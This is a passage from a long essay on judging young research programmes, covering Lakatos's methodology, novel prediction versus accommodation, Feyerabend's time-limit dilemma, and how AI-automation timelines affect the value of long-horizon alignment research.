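Under the contributor's forecast, a five-year programme has about an even chance of finishing in time. Success in the invented example would then be worth 50 instead of 100, and the value of the staged bet would fall from +1.4 to about −0.9. On Erdil's view, the deadline would barely change that value. Two people who agree about a programme's merits can therefore disagree about whether to start it because they expect different deadlines.

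Someone unsure of the deadline can work out a programme's value under each scenario and weight the results by probability. The most probable scenario may not matter most, because a person may be able to achieve more in a less probable one. Forethought's term for how much a person can achieve in a scenario is *leverage*. *Broad Timelines* argues that short timelines have more leverage, partly because they are riskier and partly because a world that has changed less is easier to plan for.

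Forethought thinks that whether to prepare for early or late automation depends on who is acting. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start at once would manage this, but thinks funders have more leverage if automation comes later. These figures rest on guesses, including how much influence authoritarian governments will have, so they are useful mainly for showing what the choice depends on.

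Forethought says that strategies which take a long time to produce results are most valuable on long timelines, but that people cannot always postpone such work without loss. Someone who waits to learn whether timelines are long loses years in which they could have started.

### Whether AI could finish the work

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) challenged the assumption that a programme must finish before the deadline to be useful. Nesov posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish informally. He had in mind agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on goals, reasoning and agency that might take people decades to make practical.

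Nesov argues that AI systems able to do alignment research will need directions, and that people can direct them along a line of research only as well as they understand it themselves. A partly developed agenda could serve as a prompt for such systems. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. So partial progress before the deadline has value even if nobody could have finished the work without AI. Nesov adds that this holds even for someone who gives little weight to long timelines.

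For Nesov's argument to hold, AIs that are capable researchers have to exist while their work can still help, somebody has to set them to this agenda, the human head start has to improve what they produce, and people have to be able to trust the result. The programme itself no longer has to finish in time. Researchers have since begun experiments with automated alignment researchers, and the results may show how far some of these conditions can be met.

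People who replied to Nesov's post questioned most of them. Nikola Jurkovic doubted that AI systems would be put to work on an agenda that AI company leaders did not respect. He concluded that researchers should try to make their agendas credible, since otherwise their work would probably be wasted. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that outsiders could direct publicly available models themselves. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies control most of the computing power and would devote more of it to their own research once they could automate that research. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might also withhold models above some level of capability, for instance if the models became extremely useful for cyberwarfare.

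Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He argued that deep theory takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems, and that if current work on agent foundations points in the wrong direction, handing it to AI systems might entrench bad ideas. He also asked whether the argument was motivated reasoning, since it gives theorists a reason to continue what they were already doing. That question is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

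It is also unclear how much the human work would contribute. Knight Lee asked whether some ideas need so much superintelligence to complete that the initial human progress becomes negligible. An AI system that could finish decades of theory in a few months might repeat the first few human years in days. The human work would then matter mainly for its choice of direction, as Nesov himself emphasises, and choosing a good direction might not require years of development.

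Nesov's argument shows that work unfinished at the deadline can be worth something. His title makes the stronger claim that the work is worth *as much* as before, which depends on conditions that nobody has measured. A commenter, Mis-Understandings, makes the useful point that if AI systems will soon take over the research, the most important things for people to produce now are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it is workable. An agenda without standards of success would be especially dangerous to hand over, since its human authors could not tell whether the AI had succeeded.

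### Where the arithmetic fails

The probabilities in these calculations are usually invented, and small differences between them can change whether a bet is worth making. The staged bet is worth +1.4 if the programme has a 5% chance of being sound and −0.3 if it has a 3% chance. Nobody can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance for ideas with no track record. Nyrup warns that the mathematics can give a misleading impression of precision when estimates of benefit and harm are vague. He uses his models to clarify the logic of a choice, and does not claim that scientists would generally do better if they tried to maximise expected value.

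In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce gives a comic example of misplaced precision. A surveyor called Phoenix measured one part of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores with extraordinary exactness and at great expense, but took the other part from a driver's guess. It is similarly wasteful to refine the cost of a research programme to the nearest pound when its chance of success is a guess.

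People can still use the sums to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. Full commitment to the invented programme makes sense only if its chance of being sound is above 10%, and the staged bet only if that chance is above about 3.3%. Someone who is sure the chance is between 4% and 8% can choose the staged bet without settling the exact figure. If she can only narrow it to between 0.1% and 20%, her range spans both thresholds and the formula doesn't settle the choice.

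The value of success can be harder to estimate than its probability. Fischer remarks that there are very few general guidelines for comparing one gain in knowledge with another. He describes a 2023 report by Roser and colleagues that compared 25 proposed colliders. They estimated costs with a 30-parameter model and used stand-ins for the benefits, chiefly collision energy and luminosity, a measure of how many collisions a machine can produce. They could use these stand-ins because particle physicists already agreed that more energy and more luminosity would help them. People who want to compare alignment agendas have no such agreed quantities, and a programme meant to change how its members think about goals or agency may lead to results that they can't yet describe, let alone value.

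Even a known gain in knowledge may not be measurable on the same scale as money and time. Nyrup considers dividing the gain by the cost instead of subtracting the cost, but then a project expected to leave people worse informed would look better the more it cost. He prefers to fix a budget and ask which set of hypotheses would yield the most knowledge for it. This avoids putting a price on knowledge, though somebody must still judge which knowledge is worth more.

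Research that may do harm needs different treatment, because the staged bet was attractive only because quitting limited the loss. Quitting stops the spending, but it cannot withdraw a dangerous method that others have already learned. If the first stage of the invented programme carried one chance in five hundred of a harm valued at −1,000, the value of the bet would fall by 2, which is more than its gain. That estimate of the chance of harm would affect the result most, yet estimates of such small chances are among the least reliable.

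Nyrup mentions an alternative, precautionary rule: a line of research is worth pursuing only if its worst potential consequence is acceptable. Applying the rule doesn't require estimating a probability, but someone still has to decide which consequences count. This is difficult because an imaginative critic can think of a catastrophe that might follow from almost any project, and a supporter can do the same for abandoning it.

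## What a novel prediction shows, and when a young programme can make one

A staged bet on a research programme is worthwhile only if sound programmes show some early sign more often than unsound ones do. The sign philosophers have debated longest is a successful *novel prediction*, which Lakatos made the mark of a progressive programme. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and that scientific thinkers should not lay much stress on them. Philosophers still disagree, partly because they mean different things by "novel", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains.

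### What counts as novel

By the simplest definition, a prediction is novel if nobody knew whether it was true when the theorist proposed the theory. Popper also wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that without the theory, people would have expected something else to happen.

Lakatos compared a programme's predictions with those of its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he mainly counted a prediction as novel if it was surprising, meaning that neither the programme's earlier theories, nor any rival programme, nor conventional wisdom already implied it. One of his chief examples was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley observed part of the comet's path, used Newton's mechanics to calculate its long elliptical orbit, and worked out when and where it would reappear, which it did decades later. Astronomers without Newton's theory might have noticed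 a comet returning at regular intervals, but they could not have predicted the time and place so exactly. The followers of Descartes and Ptolemy had no prediction as precise.

Comparison with rivals also shows what was new in Einstein's best-known prediction. General relativity implies that the Sun bends passing starlight, so a star seen near the Sun's edge during an eclipse should appear out of place by about 1.74 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). But physicists who thought of light as particles had derived half of this shift from Newton's theory a century earlier, as the historian of science Brush (2010) notes in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*. Relative to Newton's theory, only the size of the shift was new.

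Mercury's orbit was a problem for definitions of novelty based on time. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun turns slightly more than expected. Under them, general relativity's success in explaining this was not novel, but it would have been if astronomers had happened to measure the orbit after the theory appeared. It seems wrong for an accident of timing to change how much the same measurement supports the same theory.

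In 1973 Elie Zahar, a philosopher who developed Lakatos's ideas, proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that guided the construction of the theory. His example was Mercury's orbit, which was already known but which, he argued, Einstein had not used to build general relativity. Michael Gardner later pointed out that being outside the guiding problem and not being used to build the theory are different conditions, since a theorist may hope to explain a fact without using it. Most philosophers now prefer the second condition, which they call *use-novelty*. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if she knew about it.

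This change allows a new programme to earn credit by explaining old puzzles, but it is much harder to check whether a fact was used to build a theory than when the fact was discovered. Someone who knows a fact may shape a theory to fit it without noticing. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin also object that a theory's standing should not depend on its inventor's hopes and intentions. Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field*, their survey of work on novel prediction, that Zahar's own example is still disputed.

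### How much one success should change a judgement

An invented example shows why surprise matters. Suppose that a young theory has a 5% chance of being true and that, if it is true, a certain outcome has a probability of 90%. Let q be the probability of the same outcome if the theory is false. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the theory is true after people observe the outcome is

P(true | outcome) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × q)

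If q is 10%, this comes to 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32%. If q is 80%, it comes to 0.045 ÷ 0.805, which is under 6%. The theory fits the outcome equally well in both cases, but in the second the outcome was likely anyway. A failed prediction also lowers the theory's chance more when the prediction was risky, to about 0.6% if q is 10% but only to about 2.6% if q is 80%.

A theory with a 32% chance of being true is still probably false, so the success doesn't justify accepting it, though it could be a good reason to work on it. Full commitment to the previous section's invented programme made sense above a 10% chance of soundness, and one risky success would raise a programme's chance from 5% to well above that threshold. A second success, equally risky and independent of the first, would raise the chance to 81%.

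The weak point of the calculation is q, because "the theory is false" covers every other theory that might produce the same outcome, including theories that nobody has thought of. In 1915–16 Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom to elliptical orbits, added a correction from special relativity, and predicted a small change in the spectrum of light that atoms emit. Friedrich Paschen confirmed the prediction in 1916. Until 1925 physicists regarded the result as important evidence for both relativity and Bohr's model. They then found that they could derive Sommerfeld's formula from the new quantum mechanics and electron spin, without using relativity directly. Bohr's model turned out to be wrong, even though this precise prediction had been confirmed. But the model had been very fruitful, as Brush remarks, so the physicists who took the success as a reason to keep working on it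 had not wasted their time.

Bayes' theorem takes no account of when evidence was found. Known facts raise a technical difficulty, because a known fact has a probability of 1 and so cannot change the probability of a theory. Colin Howson suggested using the probabilities a person would have had if she did not know the fact. Mercury's orbit, which was already known when general relativity was proposed, can then support the theory in the same way as a later observation. If predictions deserve extra credit, it must be because we can learn something else from their timing.

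### Whether prediction is better than explanation afterwards

Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists. The first uses her theory to predict something new, and an experiment confirms it. The second collects the evidence first and then alters her theory to fit it, which philosophers call *accommodation*. The third does the same in secret and then announces the result as a prediction. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. But if evidence supports a theory just as strongly when it is accommodated as when it is predicted, she has lied only about something incidental.

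Data can sometimes support a theory that was built to fit them, even though they had no chance of refuting it. One explanation of why novel predictions matter assumes the opposite, and it is wrong as a general rule. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from a list of the students' scores. The claim about the average is built from the data and will fit them whatever they are. But it could not have fitted them if it were false, so they support it as strongly as data can.

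John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that the theory is more credible because of these grounds, not because of the timing. If the theory was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data makes it no more credible.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends prediction with an example about coin tosses. A subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. People give her about an even chance of being right. Another subject writes down a random-looking sequence of 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 tosses all match it. His last entry is also heads, and people are almost certain that he is right. Both sequences fit the same 99 results,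 but the second subject has given strong evidence that he has a reliable way of predicting tosses, while the first has shown only that she can repeat results she has already seen. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who had put the odds against such a method at a billion to one should now believe in it.

On this account, a successful prediction is evidence about the method that produced the theory, so it makes no difference to someone who is already sure that the method is reliable or that it is guesswork. Marc Lange showed that the coin-toss example also depends on the tosses looking random. If the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, people have almost as much confidence in the subject who watched them as in the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern.

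A field with many forecasters also needs a higher standard for predictive success. Eric Barnes imagined a community of people who predict coin tosses. If the community is large enough, someone who predicts every toss correctly looks like a lottery winner. About one in a thousand people who guess ten tosses will get them all right, so a record of ten successes is less impressive if many other people were guessing.

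Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different reason to value prediction, based on *overfitting*. Measurements contain errors, and a complicated enough curve can pass through every point on a graph by following the errors as well as the real pattern. Such a curve overfits the data, so it predicts new measurements badly. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all the data. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she has not overfitted, but Annie's good fit is not.

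This advantage can disappear if we are able to examine the theories. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict by rewarding its fit and penalising its complexity:

score = log P(data | the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Hitchcock and Sober hold that it no longer matters who predicted what when we can compare Penny's and Annie's theories by their scores. Douglas and Magnus reply that nobody has a comparable formula for whole theories. A Newtonian description of a particular system has a definite number of parameters, but Newtonian mechanics in general does not. So scientists may have no better way than a new prediction to check whether they have adjusted a theory too much.

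John Worrall goes further than Hitchcock and Sober in rejecting the importance of dates. He thinks whether data support a theory depends on whether the theorist needed them to build it. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work it out from the bright and dark bands that appear when this light passes through two slits. The bands then support the claim about the wavelength only if there is independent reason to accept the wave theory, and they give no support to the wave theory itself. The physicist can then use the wavelength to calculate the pattern from a single slit. That pattern supports the wave theory, even if people saw it long before she made the calculation.

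Worrall's view explains how old facts can favour one theory over another. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's theory leads us to expect this, because we watch the planets from an Earth that periodically passes them. Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them until they fitted the observations. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory in a way that it doesn't support Ptolemy's.

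Douglas and Magnus object that Worrall's view is too strict, because it implies that facts used to build a general theory cannot support it. His view also requires a theory with a clear mathematical structure, so that one can tell which facts its author needed to build it. Young theories often lack such a structure. It then helps to know when a fact was discovered, because nobody can have fitted a theory to a fact that nobody yet knew. This seems to me the most practical reason for a judge of young programmes to ask for predictions in advance.

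### How scientists have weighed predictions

Historians have looked for signs that scientists give predictions extra credit. In November 1919 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that observations of that year's eclipse confirmed Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight, and Einstein became famous overnight. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that most physicists who commented in the first two or three years gave light-bending the same weight as Mercury's orbit, which was already known. Those who gave light-bending more weight did so because they thought the data more definitive.

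Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's motion as stronger evidence than light-bending. The measurements were more accurate, and the calculation depended on a deeper part of the theory. The fact's age also helped, because astronomers had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's motion within Newtonian theory and had found only implausible additions, so another explanation seemed unlikely to turn up. Light-bending was new, and critics had only begun to look for alternatives. Some suggested that an extended atmosphere round the Sun refracted the light, but an atmosphere dense enough to do this would also slow passing comets, and they are not slowed. In the terms of the earlier calculation, physicists had a fair idea of q for Mercury but needed about ten years to settle it for light-bending.

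In the technical literature after 1923 that Brush examined, Richard Tolman was the only physicist who explicitly treated light-bending as better evidence because Einstein had predicted it. The astronomer Donald Menzel wrote something similar in 1929. Scientists do not always publish their reasons, so the timing of the prediction may still have influenced others, but it is hard to argue that they openly followed a rule of giving predictions more weight.

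Brush concludes that the main value of a successful novel prediction is favourable publicity. He adds that the eclipse results forced scientists to consider a theory that they might otherwise have ignored or rejected. The results therefore affected whether scientists pursued the theory, even if they had little to do with whether scientists accepted it. The prediction also gave sceptics something to test. Several astronomers in California doubted general relativity and did not understand it, but they had the equipment and skill to test it. After the eclipse of 1922, W. W. Campbell of the Lick Observatory confirmed Einstein's figure, and he and other astronomers ended up defending the theory in order to defend their own measurements.

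Chemists' response to Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table may be the best example of scientists giving predictions special weight. Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that their properties recurred at intervals. In 1871 he claimed that gaps in the pattern were undiscovered elements, and he described three of them in detail. Most scientists were sceptical. Then chemists discovered gallium, and four years later scandium, and both matched his descriptions. The Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882, before anyone had found the third element, germanium.

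Maher argues that only the special value of prediction can explain this change of attitude, because Mendeleev's table already contained 62 elements and two more added little evidence. But counting elements may understate what those two added. The 62 known elements could not show that a gap in the pattern marked a missing element, and gallium and scandium were the first two tests of that claim. Chemists could therefore have had good reason to expect germanium without giving extra weight to the predictions for having come before the discoveries.

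Brush, who found that physicists gave little weight to novelty, concluded in a 1996 study that novel predictions did help win acceptance for the periodic table. Worrall and the historian of chemistry Eric Scerri dispute this. Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear how much of that acceptance was due to the predictions and how much to the table's success in ordering what chemists already knew. Some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong. His table also needed a new column when chemists discovered argon, which had no place in it. The new column looked like more than a rescue because chemists soon used it to predict neon and other gases.

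### Why young programmes have trouble predicting

A young programme may be unable to make a novel prediction because its hard core often implies nothing observable without auxiliary assumptions. Newton's laws alone, for example, don't predict the path of a planet. When Halley predicted a comet's return, he had a developed mechanics and records of the comet's path. Members of a new programme may first have to build the theory that connects their central ideas to something they can measure, which can be most of the work.

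Douglas and Magnus give an example from human biology, where some researchers explain the small size of people who grow up in harsh conditions as an adaptation and others explain it as damage. Neither approach can be tested directly. A researcher who favours adaptation must derive a more specific claim, such as that smaller people do better when food is scarce because they need less of it. She must then choose something measurable, perhaps physical performance, to stand for evolutionary fitness. If the test fails, the reason may be that she chose a poor measure.

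A prediction from an unfinished theory can also be premature. Before he completed general relativity, Einstein predicted that starlight would shift by only 0.87 seconds of arc. A German expedition went to the Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. Accurate measurements would have shown twice the shift he predicted. He corrected the figure in November 1915, as Brush recounts, so by the time anyone tested the theory it gave the right answer. If the shift had been measured before then, the correction might have looked like an adjustment to fit the data, even if Einstein had reached it by the same reasoning. The case shows why a first failed prediction shouldn't decide the fate of a whole programme, and Lakatos would have given a new programme some leniency anyway.

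Some programmes make successful predictions early. Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913 and predicted that electrons passing through a thin gas would produce no radiation until their energy exceeded a critical value. James Franck and Gustav Hertz confirmed this in 1914. The model was incomplete and inconsistent with accepted theory, but it yielded a definite number that physicists could check with existing apparatus. A programme can therefore make a prediction before it is finished, as long as some part of it is precise enough and researchers can borrow the remaining assumptions.

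Mendeleev needed even less theory, because he could predict from a pattern without knowing what caused it. Such predictions are easier to make, but they carry a greater risk of mistaking a coincidence for a real pattern. Bode's law, a formula that fitted the sizes of the known planetary orbits, correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but then failed for Neptune. Nobody could explain why the formula should hold, so astronomers could easily dismiss its two successes as flukes.

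When a young programme has a success that its members can explain, Douglas and Magnus think it may be "our main indicator that there is something worth pursuing further". A theory can succeed in this way before anyone knows whether it will unify a field. People can also agree more easily on whether a prediction came true than on whether a theory is simple or explains much. If an explanation has led to one new fact, there is some reason to expect it to lead to others. Part of the credit goes to the scientists' methods and background assumptions, including some they have never written down, and this gives other people a reason to adopt them.

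Douglas and Magnus mention quantum mechanics as a theory that made successful predictions from the beginning. According to Brush, however, Werner Heisenberg published the first version in July 1925, and experts in atomic physics had accepted the theory by 1927, before anyone confirmed a prediction that it had made in advance. The two accounts may differ partly over the meaning of "predict", which physicists often apply to any fact that follows from a theory, known or not. Between July 1925 and February 1927, 80 authors in 14 countries submitted 203 papers on quantum mechanics. Many of them were drawn by its beauty and its power to explain measurements that the older quantum theory could not.

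The lack of a novel prediction therefore does not by itself show that a programme is unpromising. But the physicists of 1925 could test their theory against many precise, unexplained measurements. Alignment researchers who study systems that do not yet exist have no comparable data, which is one reason Richard Ngo pressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, for advance predictions from his theories about advanced AI.

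## How long it is reasonable to persist without success

A programme that has made no successful prediction after two years may just be new, but that explanation is much weaker after thirty. Lakatos's test takes time into account because it judges a programme by its successive versions. In his 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he calls a programme *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts something novel, and *empirically progressive* if observations also confirm some of these predictions. He considers a programme degenerating unless it is both.

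In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos required each new version of a programme to predict more than the last, but required confirmation only "intermittently". Few programmes would pass for long if every version needed a confirmed prediction at once. The physicist with the straying planet meets the first requirement, because his unseen planet and his dust cloud each give astronomers something new to look for. He could go on for years without a success and still not be degenerating in the ordinary sense of making excuses. Members of a degenerating programme change their theory only to fit what other people have already found.

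### What leniency protects

In a 1973 radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos said that "one must treat budding programmes leniently", since they may need decades to become empirically progressive. In the 1970 essay, he gave a more exact condition for this leniency. Scientists should not drop a young programme merely because it has failed to overtake a powerful rival, as long as it would count as progressive without that rival. His example is the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. For decades it lagged behind a theory that described how heat behaves without explaining what heat is. Then, in 1905, the kinetic theory yielded an explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. After that, it looked like a discovery about atoms rather than a speculative redescription of known facts about heat.

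Leniency towards a research programme also means tolerating predictions that fail for a long time. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, which is called *stellar parallax*. Tycho Brahe looked for it with the best instruments of the sixteenth century and found nothing. Copernicans replied that the stars must be too far away for the shift to be visible. They were right, though their reply sounded like an excuse because it put the stars enormously farther away than anyone had supposed. Nobody measured a convincing parallax until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel found that the star 61 Cygni shifts by about a third of a second of arc.

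Copernicus had published his theory in 1543, so the wait was almost three hundred years. During that time Kepler, Galileo and Newton gave the programme one success after another, and by 1838 hardly any astronomer doubted that the Earth moves. The case is a good argument for tolerating one persistent failure in a programme that is otherwise doing well, but a poor one for tolerating three centuries without any success.

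Bohr's atom needed a different kind of tolerance, since it contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. Lakatos thought physicists should carry on with the new programme while still treating the contradiction as a problem to be solved. He thought it was a mistake to stop work until somebody removed the contradiction. Max Planck, who had introduced the quantum in 1900, spent years trying to fit it into classical physics, and failed. Lakatos also thought it was a mistake to decide that contradictions don't matter, as some of Bohr's followers did.

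For about ten years, this patience with Bohr's programme produced results. When some spectral lines that the theory predicted failed to appear, for example, Wolfgang Pauli proposed his exclusion principle, which limits how electrons can share an atom. It accounted for the missing lines, improved the explanation of the periodic table and predicted facts that nobody yet knew. Then the successes stopped. Bohr's theory of the light emitted by molecules led to a formula that observation refuted, and his supporters replaced the term m² in it with m(m + 1). The new formula fitted the observations, but they had no other reason for the change. They made more and more such patches until wave mechanics, which Louis de Broglie began in 1924, replaced the programme. Lakatos held that it was rational to put up with the contradiction while the programme was advancing, and irrational to defend it afterwards.

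His leniency allows a young programme to wait for its predictions to be confirmed, but the programme should already be making some. People who cite him in defence of a programme that predicts nothing are asking for more than he clearly offered. He did mention in a footnote that some might call the sheltered period "prescientific" and recognise the programme as science only in retrospect. That term describes its members' position more accurately, but it gives them no reason to expect success.

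### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos did not consider even degeneration a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme, since it might recover. He thought the objective reason for eliminating it was a rival that explained its past successes and went on to predict more. Feyerabend set out a difficulty with this view in *Consolations for the Specialist*, his contribution to the same 1970 volume.

Lakatos had objected to Popper's followers that it is a mistake to reject a theory at its first failure, because it may improve. He therefore judged a programme over a series of versions. But a programme that has been degenerating for years may improve too, so this judgement gives nobody a reason to stop unless it comes with a time limit. A limit of fifty years would have ended Prout's programme, which began in 1815, about half a century too early, since physicists rescued it only after 1910. A longer limit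 would spare Prout's programme but might end another that was about to recover. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, people can work on a degenerating programme for as long as they like and still meet the standard, which is why Feyerabend called standards of this sort a "verbal ornament".

Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. A philosopher can say how a programme has done so far, but scientists decide what to work on. In the 1973 talk he said that it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme and try to turn it round. Honesty requires only that its supporters keep the record public and don't deny the risk they are taking.

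This answer did not satisfy Feyerabend. Motterlini, in *For and Against Method*, reconstructs the exchange as an imaginary dialogue based on the two men's writings. Feyerabend compares Lakatos's honest scientist to a thief who may steal as much as he wants and still be praised by the police, as long as he admits it. Lakatos then says that editors should refuse to publish the papers of a degenerating programme and foundations should refuse to fund it. Feyerabend points out that this brings the advice back, because scientists who are free to persist will have no money and nowhere to publish.

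The comparison with the thief is somewhat unfair, because a thief who confesses still has the goods, whereas a scientist who publishes her failed predictions gives recruits and funders a reason to withhold their time and money. But she can do this only if she made predictions that could fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos saw successive drafts of Feyerabend's argument during the last six years of his life, and that his surviving letters contain many threats to demolish it but no worked-out reply.

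Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, tried to repair the advice in 1976 by directing it at the scientific community instead of the individual. One chemist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, but it would be unreasonable for all chemists to do so while a progressive rival was short of people. Motterlini gives his Lakatos a similar proposal, that a community should put most, but not all, of its resources into the programme that has been progressing. This assumes that past progress is some guide to future progress. Lakatos was willing to assume that, and had urged Popper to accept a "whiff" of induction for much the same purpose. But "most" is as vague as "for a while", and it is hard to cut back a programme that has only one small research group. In the encyclopedia article he co-wrote, Musgrave still describes the problem as open.

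The dilemma is less serious if people accept that any rule will sometimes be wrong. Feyerabend is right that any time limit would end some programmes that might have recovered. But the staged bet described earlier was worth making even though people sometimes quit a sound programme. Whether a fifty-year limit is a good one depends on how many programmes recover after fifty years and on what else their members could have done with the time. We cannot determine either from the story of Prout alone.

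The dispute over IQ shows how quickly a verdict on a research programme can go wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, used the test to compare two explanations of why groups of people differ in average IQ. He concluded that the hereditarian programme, which explained the differences mainly by genes, was doing better, and that the environmental programme was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published data from fourteen countries in which average scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. The higher scorers were the children or grandchildren of the lower scorers, so genetic differences could not account for the gap. The rise is now called the *Flynn effect*, and in the encyclopedia's view it put the environmental programme ahead.

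The Flynn effect shows that the environment can produce differences as large as those in dispute, which many hereditarians had thought implausible, but it does not settle what causes any particular difference between groups living at the same time. Nor does the reversal refute Lakatos, who always said that degenerating programmes can recover. But if funders had taken Urbach's verdict as a reason to stop paying for environmental research, they would have stopped thirteen years before the evidence shifted in its favour. Flynn found the gains by comparing how different generations had scored on the same tests. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted such a result from the environmental programme's record in 1974.

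### When to stop looking for evidence

If appraisals are this unstable, a researcher might do better to stop consulting them for a while and get on with the work. In *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak examines when this is reasonable. She argues that having faith in a claim means being willing to act on it without first looking for more evidence, not believing it more strongly than the evidence allows.

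The statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at more evidence before deciding, provided that looking uses no resources and delaying does no harm. She can expect to do better if the evidence might change her decision. For her, such faith is rational only if getting the evidence uses resources or the delay does harm, as is often the case in research. A group that reopens its basic assumptions every few months may never build anything on them, and some projects yield no informative evidence until people have worked on them for years.

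Buchak also thinks that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does, though many decision theorists disagree. On her view, such a person can have reason to refuse evidence even when it is free. An invented example shows how. Suppose a cautious researcher values a gamble by the rule

value = worse outcome + p² × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the chance of the better outcome. Expected value would use p instead of p². She is 90% sure that a line of work is sound. Committing to it is worth 100 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and she has a safe alternative worth 70. By her rule, committing is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, so she prefers it.

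Someone now offers her a free test that gives a bad result for 30% of unsound lines of work, but also for 10% of sound ones. After a bad result, the chance that her line is sound would be 75%. Continuing would then be worth 0.75² × 100, or about 56, so she would switch to the safe alternative, which is worth 70. If she takes the test, she therefore has a 93% chance of ending up with at least 70 and an 81% chance of getting the other 30 as well. Under her rule, this is worth 0.93² × 70 + 0.81² × 30, or about 80.2, slightly less than the 81 from committing without the test. She does better to skip the test because it is more likely to turn her away from sound work than from unsound work. If it caught 90% of unsound lines, taking it would be worth about 88.3, and she should take it.

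The refusal was reasonable because she was already confident and the test was weak. An early supporter of an unlikely theory is not confident that it is true, but she may be confident that it deserves five years of her work, and that is what she has to decide.

In a later paper, *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), Buchak adds that people who keep a commitment through some contrary evidence can finish long and risky projects that they would otherwise abandon at the first setback. This is a reason to set a period during which one won't reconsider unless strong evidence arrives. It doesn't oblige a funder, who may have been less confident from the start, to make the same commitment.

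### Neural networks and supersymmetry

Neural network research is one of two modern programmes that have tested this kind of patience. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest such networks. They proved that these networks cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with an extra layer of units between input and output can compute it, but nobody then had a good general method for training them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the networks this way would be fruitless. Interest and funding declined, although historians disagree about how much of the decline the book caused.

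In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers to form useful internal representations. Within a few years Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such a network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used similar systems to read cheques. Many researchers nonetheless preferred other methods through the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a large neural network in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

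Forty-three years passed between the critique in 1969 and that result in 2012. A fifteen-year limit would have ended the programme in 1984, two years before the work on backpropagation became widely known, but a rule requiring some definite advance every twenty years would have let it continue. Its supporters had successes along the way, as Lakatos required, though these were small compared with what they hoped for. Much of what they lacked came from elsewhere. Video games had created the demand for fast graphics chips, and the internet supplied the photographs. Supporters in 1975 could not have cited either as a reason for patience.

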